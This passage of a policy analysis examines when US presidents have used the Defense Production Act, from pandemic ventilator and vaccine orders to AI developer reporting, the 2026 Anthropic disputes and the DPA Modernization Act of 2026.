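| When | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
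| Penalty for refusing | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison for willful refusal | None |
| Purpose | To track risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and study industry's capacity | To strengthen cybersecurity |
| Legal basis | Section 705 of the Act | No specific law cited |

In one respect, the government could learn more from Trump's system than it did from Biden's. Under Biden's 2023 order, officials read a company's account of its own tests. With access to a model, government experts can test it themselves and may find dangers its developer missed.

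The new threshold, a test of hacking ability, would catch a dangerous model even if its training stayed below Biden's limit on computing power. But officials can apply the test only once a model exists, not while the company is still planning it.

The new review covers a much narrower subject. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

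Leading developers have reasons to volunteer. They want government customers, and a review might protect them from blame if someone later misuses a model. Developers with a poor safety record or a tight release schedule have less reason to volunteer, although officials would most want to hear from them and the 2023 duty covered them too.

### The June suspension

Trump administration officials asked Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company did not, which prompted a formal letter, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

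The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company said it could not separate foreign users from the rest on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick did not use the Defense Production Act. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, the letter cited two other provisions:

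- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

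The government acted after an American company reported that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which could give users access to the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other developers' models shared them. In a statement that LBC reported, Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

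Officials had a plausible security concern, but their legal basis was doubtful. For years, the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. The provision on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

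The Act would have been an awkward substitute. A lawyer could have cited FEMA's mask rule as a precedent for holding back a model. But the government must find that a material is scarce before it can control general civilian distribution, and its complaint about these models was that too many people could use them.

On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored access the next day. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Unlike Hegseth's threat in February, they quickly changed what the company did, though Anthropic might have improved its safeguards anyway once it knew of the problem.

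The episode also made the new review look less voluntary. Formally, a developer can decline without penalty, as the technology news site The Next Web noted when Trump signed the order. But every developer had now seen the government restrict a company's models after the company turned down an informal request. On June 26, another developer announced that it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. It called this a short-term step while officials worked out a regular process.

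### Carrying out the framework

The Trump administration developed that process out of public view. Hess (2026) reports in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July, days before the order's August 1 deadline, it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would be truly voluntary. On August 3, an official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day.

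By September 10, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since the tests could help attackers. It is less clear why they should withhold the basic rules, such as how a developer enters the review and what happens if officials find a serious danger. Commerce published that kind of detail when it proposed quarterly reporting in 2024.

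Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. It calls for independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The audits could cover dangers that the government's cybersecurity review leaves out, but the commitment relies on the companies to keep their word.

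## Why the powers were used late in some cases and freely in others

HHS announced its first rated ventilator contracts 68 days after the health emergency began, but Pfizer got a priority rating eight days after publicly asking for help. Biden waited 90 days to invoke the Act for baby formula, but he declared heat pumps essential to the national defense when there was no sudden shortage.

Officials, lobbyists and political scientists have suggested several reasons for these differences, but none fits every case. Agencies seem to have moved fastest when an experienced office was ready to use the power and the companies concerned either welcomed it or were barely affected by it. This explanation is tentative, and some of the Act's history contradicts it.

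### Dislike of state control and faith in threats

One explanation for the delays of early 2020 is that Trump and his advisers disliked government direction of industry. Trump compared it with nationalization in Venezuela. A New York Times report, cited by the legal news site Law&Crime, listed ideological aversion among the White House's reasons. If this explanation is right, presidents who distrust state control would avoid compelling companies, and those who favor it would act early.

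Some of the aversion was to a requisition power that no longer existed. Law&Crime wrongly wrote that Trump could requisition any materials he needed. A president who thinks the Act is about seizing factories will probably hesitate longer than one who knows that it mostly lets the government have its orders filled first.

In public, officials also argued that the threat of an order was enough. Navarro told reporters on March 22 that companies were volunteering and "we're getting what we need without putting the heavy hand of government down" (Michigan Public, 2020). Officials who believed this would probably hold the Act in reserve, and if they were right, we would expect companies to act before they received an order.

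Navarro's remark fits both explanations, but the administration did little to make its threat believable. That week, FEMA reversed itself within 12 hours on whether it had used the Act to get 60,000 coronavirus test kits, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020). This would have told companies very little about whether an order was coming, so it looks more like reluctance and confusion than a strategy of pressure.

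### The Chamber of Commerce in March 2020

The US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's largest business lobbies, argued in a March 20, 2020 position paper that using the Act to force major changes in global production could disrupt supply chains, worsen shortages and provoke foreign retaliation. The Chamber also wanted to postpone discussing whether to move medical production to the United States until the emergency was over, according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog about competition and special interests.

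The New York Times reported that the Chamber and the heads of major corporations had lobbied the administration against using the Act. Administration officials told the newspaper that their arguments had persuaded Trump, his economic adviser Larry Kudlow and his son-in-law Jared Kushner, as quoted in Popular Information's *A deadly corporate lobbying campaign*. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2020) cited the same report when it criticized the Chamber on March 23.

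Neil Bradley, the Chamber's policy chief, said that day that supporters of the Act had not identified a problem it could solve, according to the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group. In a letter to Warren two days later, Bradley (2020) called the Act "no panacea" but accepted that it could help with specific bottlenecks. He praised the government's action against hoarding and suggested that mask makers might expand further if voluntary agreements gave them antitrust protection.

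The evidence that the lobbying worked is better than usual because officials admitted it, though anonymously. However, the documented lobbying might account for only a week or two of delay in March, and not for the inaction in February. Azar declared the health emergency 49 days before the Chamber published its paper, and Trump signed the GM memorandum only a week after the paper appeared. ProMarket says the Chamber had been lobbying since the outbreak began, but does not date any earlier contact. ProMarket, which was plainly hostile to the Chamber, wrote that it did not know why the administration had taken so long.

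If lobbying is the main cause of the Act's uneven use, officials will have used it slowly where companies objected and quickly where companies wanted it. Business groups did not always object. In January 2021, the National Association of Manufacturers supported using the Act against COVID-19, according to Associated Industries of Missouri (2021).

### A law without duties and a post without a director

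Section 101(a) says that the president "is hereby authorized" to require priority for a contract, but not when he must do so. A hospital without masks could have complained to Congress, but it would have had little basis for suing Trump over an order he had not placed. This discretion suggests that the timing of orders would depend on each president's priorities.

A legal duty might not have changed much, judging by one that Congress did impose. In 2009, Congress created the Defense Production Act Committee to advise the president and coordinate the agencies that use the Act, and directed the president to appoint an executive director. Levin told the House subcommittee that no president ever appointed one. In 2014, Congress dropped the requirement and limited the committee's work to Title I.

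The vacant director's post is a weak explanation for the delays, though it is often cited as part of a broader one, that the government lacked the people and plans to use the Act well. A good director might have pressed HHS to train its contracting officers or to act on the lessons of the Crimson Contagion exercises. But the committee only gave advice, and the law had not required a director for more than five years before March 2020. The post was also vacant when officials rated the vaccine contracts and when Commerce sent its AI survey on time. The vacancy does show how little successive governments cared about coordination.

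The direct evidence of weak capacity is much stronger. When the pandemic began, FEMA had only a handful of people working on the Act, and few of HHS's contracting officers had experience with Title I. The problem extends to defense. According to a statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-77*, American industry could not rapidly increase weapons production because nobody had made the necessary plans or investments, and the Pentagon rarely coordinated with agencies such as Commerce. If capacity explains the delays, agencies should act faster with powers they use routinely than with powers that are new to them.

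### Physical and legal limits

Bradley's best argument was that no order can produce specialized machinery overnight or turn a textile mill into an N95 factory. Officials who understand this should use priority ratings when the government or a supplier is waiting behind other customers, and use them less when nobody has the capacity to make the product. Physical limits explain well why orders often achieve little, but they don't explain why officials sign them late, because a production line that takes months to build is a reason to start sooner.

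Fear of losing in court could also hold officials back. If so, they would be expected to prefer uses that judges would clearly uphold or that nobody would challenge. The government's purchase of shares in MP Materials rested on a debatable reading of section 303, but the company was receiving $400 million and had no reason to sue. Anthropic would have had strong reasons to challenge an order to retrain Claude, because the order would have depended on a debatable reading of Title I.

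### Votes for relief and votes for preparation

Presidents may also wait because voters reward them for responding to a disaster but not for preparing for one. The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which combined county results from US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. The spending covered relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning.

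Their statistical model compares each county with itself in other elections and removes swings that affected the whole country in a given year. It also accounts for disaster damage and the ruling party's previous vote in the county. Because a few counties received enormous sums, Healy and Malhotra measured spending on a logarithmic scale:

relief measure = ln(relief dollars per person + 1)

In their fuller model, each extra unit of this measure was associated with a gain of 0.454 percentage points for the president's party. If relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 per person, the expected gain is 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 points. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. In *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*, Malhotra (2012) put the gain from doubling relief at about 0.5 points, but the 2009 coefficient implies no more than about 0.3.

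The study found no such gain from preparedness spending, whose estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet each dollar spent on preparedness reduced damage by more than $7 within one election cycle and by about $15 in the long run. The $15 figure depends on assumed interest and depreciation rates, and because it is an average, the next project might be worth less. But the government was spending about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness, and even a much lower return would have justified moving some of that money to preparedness.

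Morvan and Paty (2023) similarly found in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* that voters did not reward mayors for prevention plans that reduced the financial damage from disasters.

Surveys, however, suggest that voters want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put prevention first, while 20 percent would put relief first. Majorities preferred prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. The sample was not random, and respondents did not have to give anything up to choose prevention, but their views held up when the researchers presented arguments for the other side.

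The findings are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues suggest this, and cite research showing that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention. A president would then gain little from quiet preparation, but might gain from preparation that voters notice. Healy and Malhotra found a hint of this in a federal program of the late 1990s that publicly involved local communities in disaster planning. The Democrats, who held the White House, did somewhat better in 2000 in the counties that took part, though other differences between the counties could explain this.

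Healy and Malhotra's results are not easy to apply to the Act. When they separated direct payments to individuals from other relief, only the direct payments won votes, and a ventilator contract or a coal plant subsidy doesn't pay voters directly. Hurricane Katrina may be a better comparison. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on relief afterwards, but the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that early coverage of the bungled logistics did lasting damage. For a president facing shortages, avoiding that kind of blame may matter more than any reward for relief.

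### The explanations compared with the cases

In the table, "fits" means the explanation predicts what officials did, and a dash means it makes no clear prediction. For the Anthropic case, the explanations have to account for both Hegseth's threat and the lack of an order.

| Explanation | Ventilators | Protective equipment | Vaccines | Baby formula | Subsidies | AI reporting | Anthropic threat |
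|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of state control | Fits | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fails |
| Business lobbying | Partly | Partly | Fits | Fails | Fits | Partly | Fails |
| A law that never requires action | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Weak administrative capacity | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fails | Partly | Fits | Fails |
| Belief that a threat is enough | Fits | Partly | Fails | Fails | – | Fails | Fits |
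| Physical limits | Partly | Fits | Fits | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Legal risk | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fails | Fits | Partly | Fits |
| Electoral reward for visible relief | Partly | Partly | Fails | Fits | Partly | Fails | – |

Many of these entries are judgment calls. The fact that the law never requires action cannot explain why presidents acted quickly in some cases and waited in others, because they had the same discretion in both. That explanation fits every case only because it would fit almost any outcome.

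Ideology explains surprisingly little about when administrations used the powers. The first Trump administration hesitated to use the Act for ventilators but readily rated vaccine contracts the same year. Trump's second administration bought a stake in a mining company, which is much closer to state ownership than a rated order is, and threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on the military's terms. Biden had promised to use the Act aggressively, but his administration placed fewer medical ratings than Trump's and waited three months to use it for the infant formula shortage. Ideology is a better explanation for the change in AI reporting, which Biden required and Trump ended on his first day back in office.

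Lobbying is a plausible explanation for how the Act was used in the vaccine contracts, since Pfizer avoided a rating while it did not want one and got one soon after it asked. It does not explain the delay over formula, because companies do not appear to have campaigned significantly against the Act. Anthropic's refusal provoked the threat to use the Act, and Hegseth seems to have cared more about who set the military's terms than about keeping a supplier happy.

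Weak capacity explains most of the uneven use of the Act during the pandemic. HHS was slow in the spring of 2020, while the vaccine program had Defense Department logistics staff. But by September officials also had six months of practice and far more money, so experience and funding may explain some of the improvement. Weak capacity does not explain the delay on baby formula. HHS issued its first authorizations four days after Biden invoked the Act, so the agency could evidently move quickly, and the delay was in deciding to invoke it. Capacity also cannot explain why the Pentagon, which issues hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, sent none to Anthropic.

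Officials' faith in threats does not explain the cases in which they imposed a legal requirement without threatening first. In 2023, Biden made reporting mandatory even though leading AI developers had already promised to share safety information. For vaccines, officials used priority ratings with little publicity and no ultimatum. The explanation does fit Hegseth's decision to threaten Anthropic, although the threat did not produce the outcome he wanted.

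Legal risk cannot explain the slowest cases, because the government's authority over medical supplies was fairly clear. It could explain why Hegseth did not carry out his threat against Anthropic, but no public evidence shows that fear of a lawsuit stopped him. He had another punishment available and used it despite its legal risks.

The electoral explanation fits baby formula best. Biden acted in a midterm election year, after the shortage had become obvious and members of both parties had demanded action. The explanation fails for vaccines, because officials gave priority ratings to at least four of the six main contracts before the 2020 election. An administration looking for votes would probably have advertised them. The explanation also fits the AI survey poorly, since confidential preparation should have been the least attractive use for winning votes.

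The energy subsidies are harder to judge. Roll Call reported that in October 2026 the administration announced money for the Constitution Pipeline alongside Mike Lawler, whose House race forecasters rated a toss-up. The funds remain available until September 30, 2027, so the administration did not need to announce them that month to meet a spending deadline. But earlier in the year, it had set aside up to $500 million for coal, more than it announced for all the other projects combined. Part of that money was for the export terminal in Oakland, where Republicans have little chance of winning. Electoral calculation may have influenced the timing of some announcements more than the overall choice of projects.

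### Whether the kind of power matters most

Alternatively, the type of power may matter more than who is president or how serious the danger is. A subsidy gives a company money and a questionnaire takes up some staff time, but an order to produce something can publicly disrupt the company's business. If this explanation is right, presidents of either party would use subsidies and questionnaires freely but hesitate to compel production, even in an emergency.

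Much of the recent record supports this. Biden and Trump disagreed about nearly everything in energy policy, but both used Title III for technologies they favored. Trump hesitated to order ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, while Biden demanded information from AI developers without waiting for an emergency. The government still surveys industry routinely. In November 2026, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to using 3D printing in defense, according to Newsroom America.

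The simplest version of the hypothesis is still wrong, because the government uses rated orders far more often than subsidies. Most of these orders are for military goods, but FEMA also placed more than five a day after the 2017 hurricanes, under President Trump, who later hesitated to use the Act for ventilators. Jacobson noted that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush both invoked the Act for electricity and natural gas companies in 2001, during California's energy crisis.

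Officials have also been slow to use powers that place little burden on companies. Bradley suggested voluntary agreements for mask makers on March 25, 2020, and FEMA did not announce one until 145 days later. Trump took the first formal step toward such agreements for munitions in June 2026, after the war with Iran had strained American reserves, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The government also did not use the Act for an early survey of medical supply chains in 2020, though a questionnaire would have been a small burden for everyone.

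Levin found no apparent use of Title III subsidies from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, a period that included two oil crises and a long stretch of the Cold War. Companies presumably wanted subsidies then too, so it must also matter whether Congress provides funds and whether the president is interested in industrial policy.

Questionnaires can also draw opposition. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warned that companies might see overuse of the Act as a risk to investment. The group was worried about what this use of presidential power might lead to, since the reports themselves placed little burden on developers.

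A better version of the hypothesis is that how readily a power is used depends on whether the company receiving the order resists and whether the agency uses that power routinely. Military contractors expect priority ratings, and the Pentagon knows how to issue them. Vaccine makers mostly accepted ratings because the ratings helped them get supplies. The people harmed were other companies' customers, such as patients waiting for Tepezza, who were much less visible than GM or 3M. Even powers that companies welcomed took months to use when the agency lacked practice, as with FEMA's voluntary agreements and the Energy Department's heat pump subsidies.

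This version also fits the best-known confrontations. GM was already preparing to make ventilators when Trump ordered it to, 3M reached an agreement within four days, and Anthropic never received an order. In none of the seven cases does the public record show the government forcing an unwilling company to make a product it was not already making or preparing to make, though presidents have been much readier to threaten this than to do it.

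But the improved hypothesis was built to fit these cases, so the fit is weak evidence for it. Three of the seven cases come from one pandemic and are hardly independent tests. The California orders may be a counterexample, because energy companies facing a crisis had reasons to prefer choosing their own customers. The president's preferences also still matter. The kind of power may help predict how easily a president can act, but not what he will use it for, such as heat pumps under Biden or coal under Trump.

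### The crises nobody considered

In all seven cases, someone publicly used the Act, announced its use or threatened to use it. A list of such cases leaves out every shortage in which officials never considered the Act. They might have solved a drug shortage by calling a few manufacturers, for example, or forgotten that the Act existed.

The missing cases could change the conclusions in either direction. If officials often overlook the Act, weak capacity is an even bigger problem than it appeared during the pandemic. If most shortages end quickly without it, waiting is more reasonable than it looks from the cases that became national scandals. Private threats are missing too, because a threat that works immediately may never become public. Hegseth's became famous partly because Anthropic refused, so the known cases may make threats look less effective than they are.

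A fairer test would be to list serious shortages, regardless of whether anyone used the Act, and then examine what officials did about each one. Even that would be difficult, because procurement databases have often failed to show which contracts carried a rating. Routine military orders are also so numerous that including them all would make it look as if officials almost never hesitated to use the Act.

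### When restraint was right

Calling an action late implies that officials should have acted sooner, but sometimes they were right to wait. The Chamber's warning about retaliation was reasonable, as the dispute over 3M's exports showed. FEMA's caution about allocating masks in March 2020 was probably right too, and Trump's doubts about the highest forecasts of ventilator demand turned out to be partly justified.

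The good outcome in that last example does not prove that the decision was good. If the forecasts had been right, the same hesitation might have led to thousands of deaths. Showing that restraint was wise would require evidence that officials had weighed the likely consequences of acting against those of waiting. The administration's shifting statements give little sign that they did.

The case for restraint is also much stronger for some powers than for others. Forcing a company to change what it makes can waste scarce workers and materials, and a mistake may be hard to reverse. Asking manufacturers where their supplies come from carries little of that risk. Bradley's objections to compelled production were no reason to delay a survey in February or the voluntary agreements he himself had recommended.

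## Proposals to change when and how the Act can be used

The most detailed proposal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would renew the Act until September 30, 2031, and rewrite much of it. It would require planning to prevent late use, and limit civilian controls and government shareholdings to prevent overuse. But it would also make large subsidies easier to approve. Others want to widen the Act for emerging technology or to narrow it, and Congress could also write a separate law for AI reporting.

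### The bill's progress

Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill on February 25, 2026, with two other Republicans and two Democrats. Hegseth had threatened Anthropic the day before, so the sponsors had probably settled most of the wording before that dispute became public. The House Financial Services Committee approved an amended version 41–0 in April.

In June, Davidson proposed adding the bill to the annual defense bill in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As of August 13, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

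Congress had not enacted the changes as of December 8. None of the nine divisions in that day's text of the defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is devoted to the Act, though one could still contain changes to it. Congress has little time left. APPA, a trade association of public power utilities, noted that the Act expires on December 11, a week before Congress is due to adjourn. If H.R. 7688 does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

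### Which orders would need an emergency

The bill would require a declared emergency for the use of some Title I powers. It would have to be a national emergency declared by the president, a disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency declared by the health secretary.

The Congressional Research Service reads this condition broadly, to mean that the president could invoke Title I only to address one of these emergencies. If that reading were right, the condition would apply to every rated order, including the hundreds of thousands that the Pentagon places each year for ordinary military goods.

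The reported text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) does not support that reading. It adds the emergency condition to section 101(b), alongside the two findings the president must already make. That section applies only when the government uses its powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The power to place rated orders is in section 101(a). The bill's main change there is to delete "or appropriate", so a president would have to deem an order necessary to promote the national defense, not just appropriate.

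The condition therefore covers control of civilian distribution, not every rated order. Without a declared emergency, FEMA could still place a rated order for its own pumps, but it could not decide how many pumps each private buyer may have.

The bill would also limit civilian controls to one year. The president could extend them by up to 180 days after personally reporting to Congress that the extension was essential to national defense.

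### The emergency condition applied to past cases

| Case | Would the bill's text require an emergency? | Was one in force? |
|---|---|---|
| GM ventilator order, 2020 | No | Yes, from January 31 |
| Mask export rule, 2020 | Probably | Yes |
| Baby formula ratings, 2022 | Probably not | Yes, for COVID-19 |
| AI developer survey, 2024 | No | Irrelevant, because the survey used Title VII |
| Threatened order to Anthropic, 2026 | Probably not | Several, but none clearly about the dispute |

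Even on the broad reading, the condition would not have delayed ventilators, because Azar's declaration on January 31, 2020, would have met it 47 days before Trump signed his first order under the Act. The condition also would not have made Trump act sooner, since it restricts when a president may use the power but does not require its use.

The new limits would most clearly have affected the mask export rule, which ran from April 2020 to the end of June 2021. If the rule counted as controlling civilian distribution, Biden would have had to report to Congress in April 2021 to keep it for the last few months. That seems a reasonable requirement for a president who wants to restrict private trade for more than a year.

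The bill's effect on Biden's use of the Act for baby formula is harder to judge. The government gave priority ratings to formula makers' orders for ingredients and filters, but it did not decide who received sugar or corn syrup across the whole market, so the bill's text would probably have allowed the ratings without an emergency. If the broad reading had required one, Biden could have pointed to the COVID-19 emergencies, which were still in force in May 2022. However, the bill requires the government to use its powers "to address" the emergency, and the main cause of the shortage was contamination at one plant. His lawyers could have argued that the pandemic had weakened supply chains, or he could have declared a new emergency.

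Anthropic would have gained little from the condition. Hegseth wanted Claude for the military, which is very different from controlling civilian distribution. If a court had nonetheless applied the condition, the administration could have cited many existing emergencies. Presidents keep dozens in force at once, mostly to support foreign sanctions, and Biden could still use Obama's 2015 emergency over cyberattacks eight years later. None has an obvious connection to the terms of a military AI contract, so Anthropic could have disputed whether the government was using the Act "to address" any of them. But Trump could have responded by declaring another emergency, which Congress can end only through a resolution that the president may veto.

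The condition is a weak protection against overuse. It would stop a president from controlling civilian markets without a public declaration, but a determined president can make one the same day.

### Faster subsidies with less control by Congress

The bill would abolish the waivers that let presidents skip the usual requirements for Title III subsidies. Presidents have used these waivers for much of their recent energy and industrial policy. Abolishing them would limit overuse less than it appears to, because the bill would also abolish the most demanding of the requirements that presidents have been waiving.

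Take the two graphite plants that were to receive $40 million each, which today would need an act of Congress unless the president waived it. Under the bill, the process would be:

1. The head of an agency with powers under the Act consults the executive director of the Defense Production Act Committee and signs the findings.
2. The agency head notifies Congress of the graphite shortage.
3. The agency funds both plants. Their combined $80 million is below the bill's new limit of $100 million.

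If the agency later added a third plant for $40 million, the total would exceed the limit. The manager of the Defense Production Act Fund would then have to notify Congress in writing, but the agency would not have to wait 30 days or get a vote.

The bill would probably speed up useful projects, because an agency head could presumably sign the findings sooner than a president, who can take up to a year. Congress would receive notices that presidents can now waive, but it would lose its vote on large projects. And because the president can fire agency heads, having them sign the findings instead would do little to restrain a president who favors a particular industry. Under the bill, the energy secretary could still have funded heat pumps for Biden or coal plants for Trump.

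Congress could keep more control by requiring itself to vote on large subsidies within a fixed period. The deadline would prevent useful projects from waiting for years, and Congress, rather than the administration, would make the final decision.

The bill would also let the president waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical minerals and technologies, or permits for the infrastructure needed to produce them. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define which regulations are relevant.

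#### The fund and government shareholdings

Under the bill, the treasury secretary would replace the defense secretary as manager of the fund, and loans and loan guarantees would require the treasury secretary's approval. If these rules had applied in 2020, the $1 billion that Congress provided that year might have been used differently. The Pentagon directed most of it to defense companies. The rules would not have guaranteed more money for gloves and gowns, because the bill does not give the treasury secretary the same veto over grants and purchases. The bill would also raise the amount the fund may carry over from year to year from $750 million to $2 billion.

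The bill would bar the government from buying shares under the Act if the purchase brought its total stake in a company to 15 percent or more. Before buying shares, the government would have to tell Congress that the company could not raise more equity privately on commercially reasonable terms. It would then have to provide the investment documents within 10 days and try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

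These limits are useful, especially the requirement to show that private investors will not provide the money. But by setting conditions for buying shares, Congress would settle in the government's favor the legal doubt about deals like the one with MP Materials.

A Senate defense panel has proposed different controls on the Pentagon's investments. It would set guardrails, create an oversight board and require briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). A board could judge each deal on its merits, but it is harder for an administration to argue for an exception to a fixed limit.

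Another provision would deny subsidies to companies in which the president, the vice president, a committee member or their close relatives hold a stake of 20 percent or more. That would prevent the most obvious self-dealing, though someone with a 19 percent stake could still profit from a subsidy.

### Plans and people for the next emergency

The bill's planning rules address late use of the Act more directly. Each agency with delegated powers would have to write a yearly strategy covering what it needs from industry, how it would use the Act to get it, and what that would cost. Agencies selected by the president would have to include detailed plans for medical supplies, critical minerals and naval shipbuilding in their first strategies.

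The committee would test these strategies at least once every five years in a table-top exercise, in which officials talk through a simulated emergency. The agencies would have to include the results in their reports.

The weakness of this approach is that agencies can ignore what they learn, as HHS did after the Crimson Contagion exercises. The bill requires the executive director to withhold money from the fund if an agency repeatedly fails to submit complete reports. This penalty may get agencies to submit complete reports, but it cannot ensure that anyone uses them.

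Agencies would also have to list every priority rating since the last report, including the "exercise or non-exercise" of ratings. If this means disclosing cases in which they considered a rating and decided against it, the list could help researchers study restraint as well as the famous cases. But routine military orders would make a complete list enormous, and the few decisions that matter for a civilian crisis could easily get lost in it.

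The bill would fill the post of executive director by assigning it to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, who oversees the president's budget. The budget director has real influence over agencies, which the advisory post that presidents left vacant lacked. But the budget director already has one of the busiest jobs in government, and may care more about saving money than about preparing for a shortage that might never come.

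To address the lack of experienced staff, the bill would also revive a reserve of outside experts who could train beforehand and join the government in an emergency. As introduced in February, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would also have let agencies hire subsidy experts without following some of the usual rules. The committee's version of the subsidy title omits this hiring provision, which is a pity, because agencies probably need permanent staff more than another report.

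One proposal would let FEMA appoint a single person as the government's contact for manufacturers that want to help during a public health emergency. That person might have answered Philips's January 2020 offer on ventilators sooner than HHS did. But the appointment would be optional, and FEMA could make it only after the health secretary had declared an emergency, which in 2020 happened ten days after Philips wrote.

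The bill would add public health emergency preparedness and response to the definition of national defense. Officials could then use the Act for respirators without having to argue that hospitals are critical infrastructure. The clarification is sensible and would help agencies justify subsidies before an outbreak. It would not have prevented the delays of 2020, when the legal authority was already fairly clear.

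### What the bill would change for AI

A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study how new technologies affect national defense and how agencies and companies could use them. It would choose which technologies to cover but would have to consider artificial intelligence, along with fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors, according to the Congressional Research Service. It would have no new power over AI developers.

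The bill's changes to section 705, which lets the government demand information, would matter more. The emergency condition would not affect reports like those Biden required, because he used section 705 to require them. But the bill would let the government demand only information "necessary" to enforce or administer the Act, instead of "necessary or appropriate". For studies of industry's capacity, the information would have to be "essential".

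Commerce could probably still ask how many companies train large models and where their computing clusters are. It would find it harder to justify questions about biological weapons tests, and might have to drop the open-ended category of "other information" from its 2024 proposal. This would reduce the risk of overuse, but officials may not know which information is essential until they have seen it. The maximum fine for refusing would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, which would still matter little to a leading developer.

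In a dispute like Anthropic's, some of the changes to Title I would help the company and others the government. The narrower word "necessary" would help Anthropic a little, because Hegseth had told the company he had many other vendors. But courts would still tend to defer to a president's judgment of what the military needs.

The bill would, however, let agencies waive or revise relevant regulations to speed up purchases of "critical technologies" under Title I. If Claude qualified, the Commerce Department might waive the rule that protects a supplier's regular terms of sale, which gave Anthropic one of its better arguments. The bill takes its definition of critical technologies from the law on foreign investment, and that definition mostly covers technologies under export controls. Two of Anthropic's models arguably met it during the 18 days of restrictions in June, but Claude may not have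 met it in February.

The bill would also send any lawsuit over an action under the Act directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic has so far done worse there than before the trial judge in California, though both of its cases concerned other laws. A single court could rule faster and more consistently, but companies would lose the chance to present evidence to a trial judge first.

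None of these changes settles whether the government can use Title I to remove a supplier's limits on how its product is used or to make a developer retrain a model. Congress could settle both questions with a short amendment to the Act.

### A wider Act or a narrower one

James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argued for a broader Act in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a 2021 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He said Congress could update the Act to support both the development and governance of AI. He also wanted officials and companies to debate its use in advance, so that they would know what to expect and could identify gaps in the law.

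This approach would mainly address late use, by giving agencies clearer authority over new technologies and letting them plan before a crisis. But unclear authority rarely caused delays, and Hegseth's threat shows how officials might use broader powers against a developer whose safety limits they dislike. Baker's call for clarity is more persuasive than the case for more power. If Congress wants presidents to be able to demand a new product from an unwilling company, it should say so openly and set conditions.

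Grabow, at the Cato Institute, worries that the Act is overused, especially to subsidize favored industries. Congress could respond by limiting the Act's definition of national defense to military needs. Under that definition, though, FEMA could not have placed rated orders after the 2017 hurricanes, and HHS could not have rated vaccine contracts. A narrower rule for subsidies alone would avoid this problem and target Title III, where the evidence of overuse is strongest.

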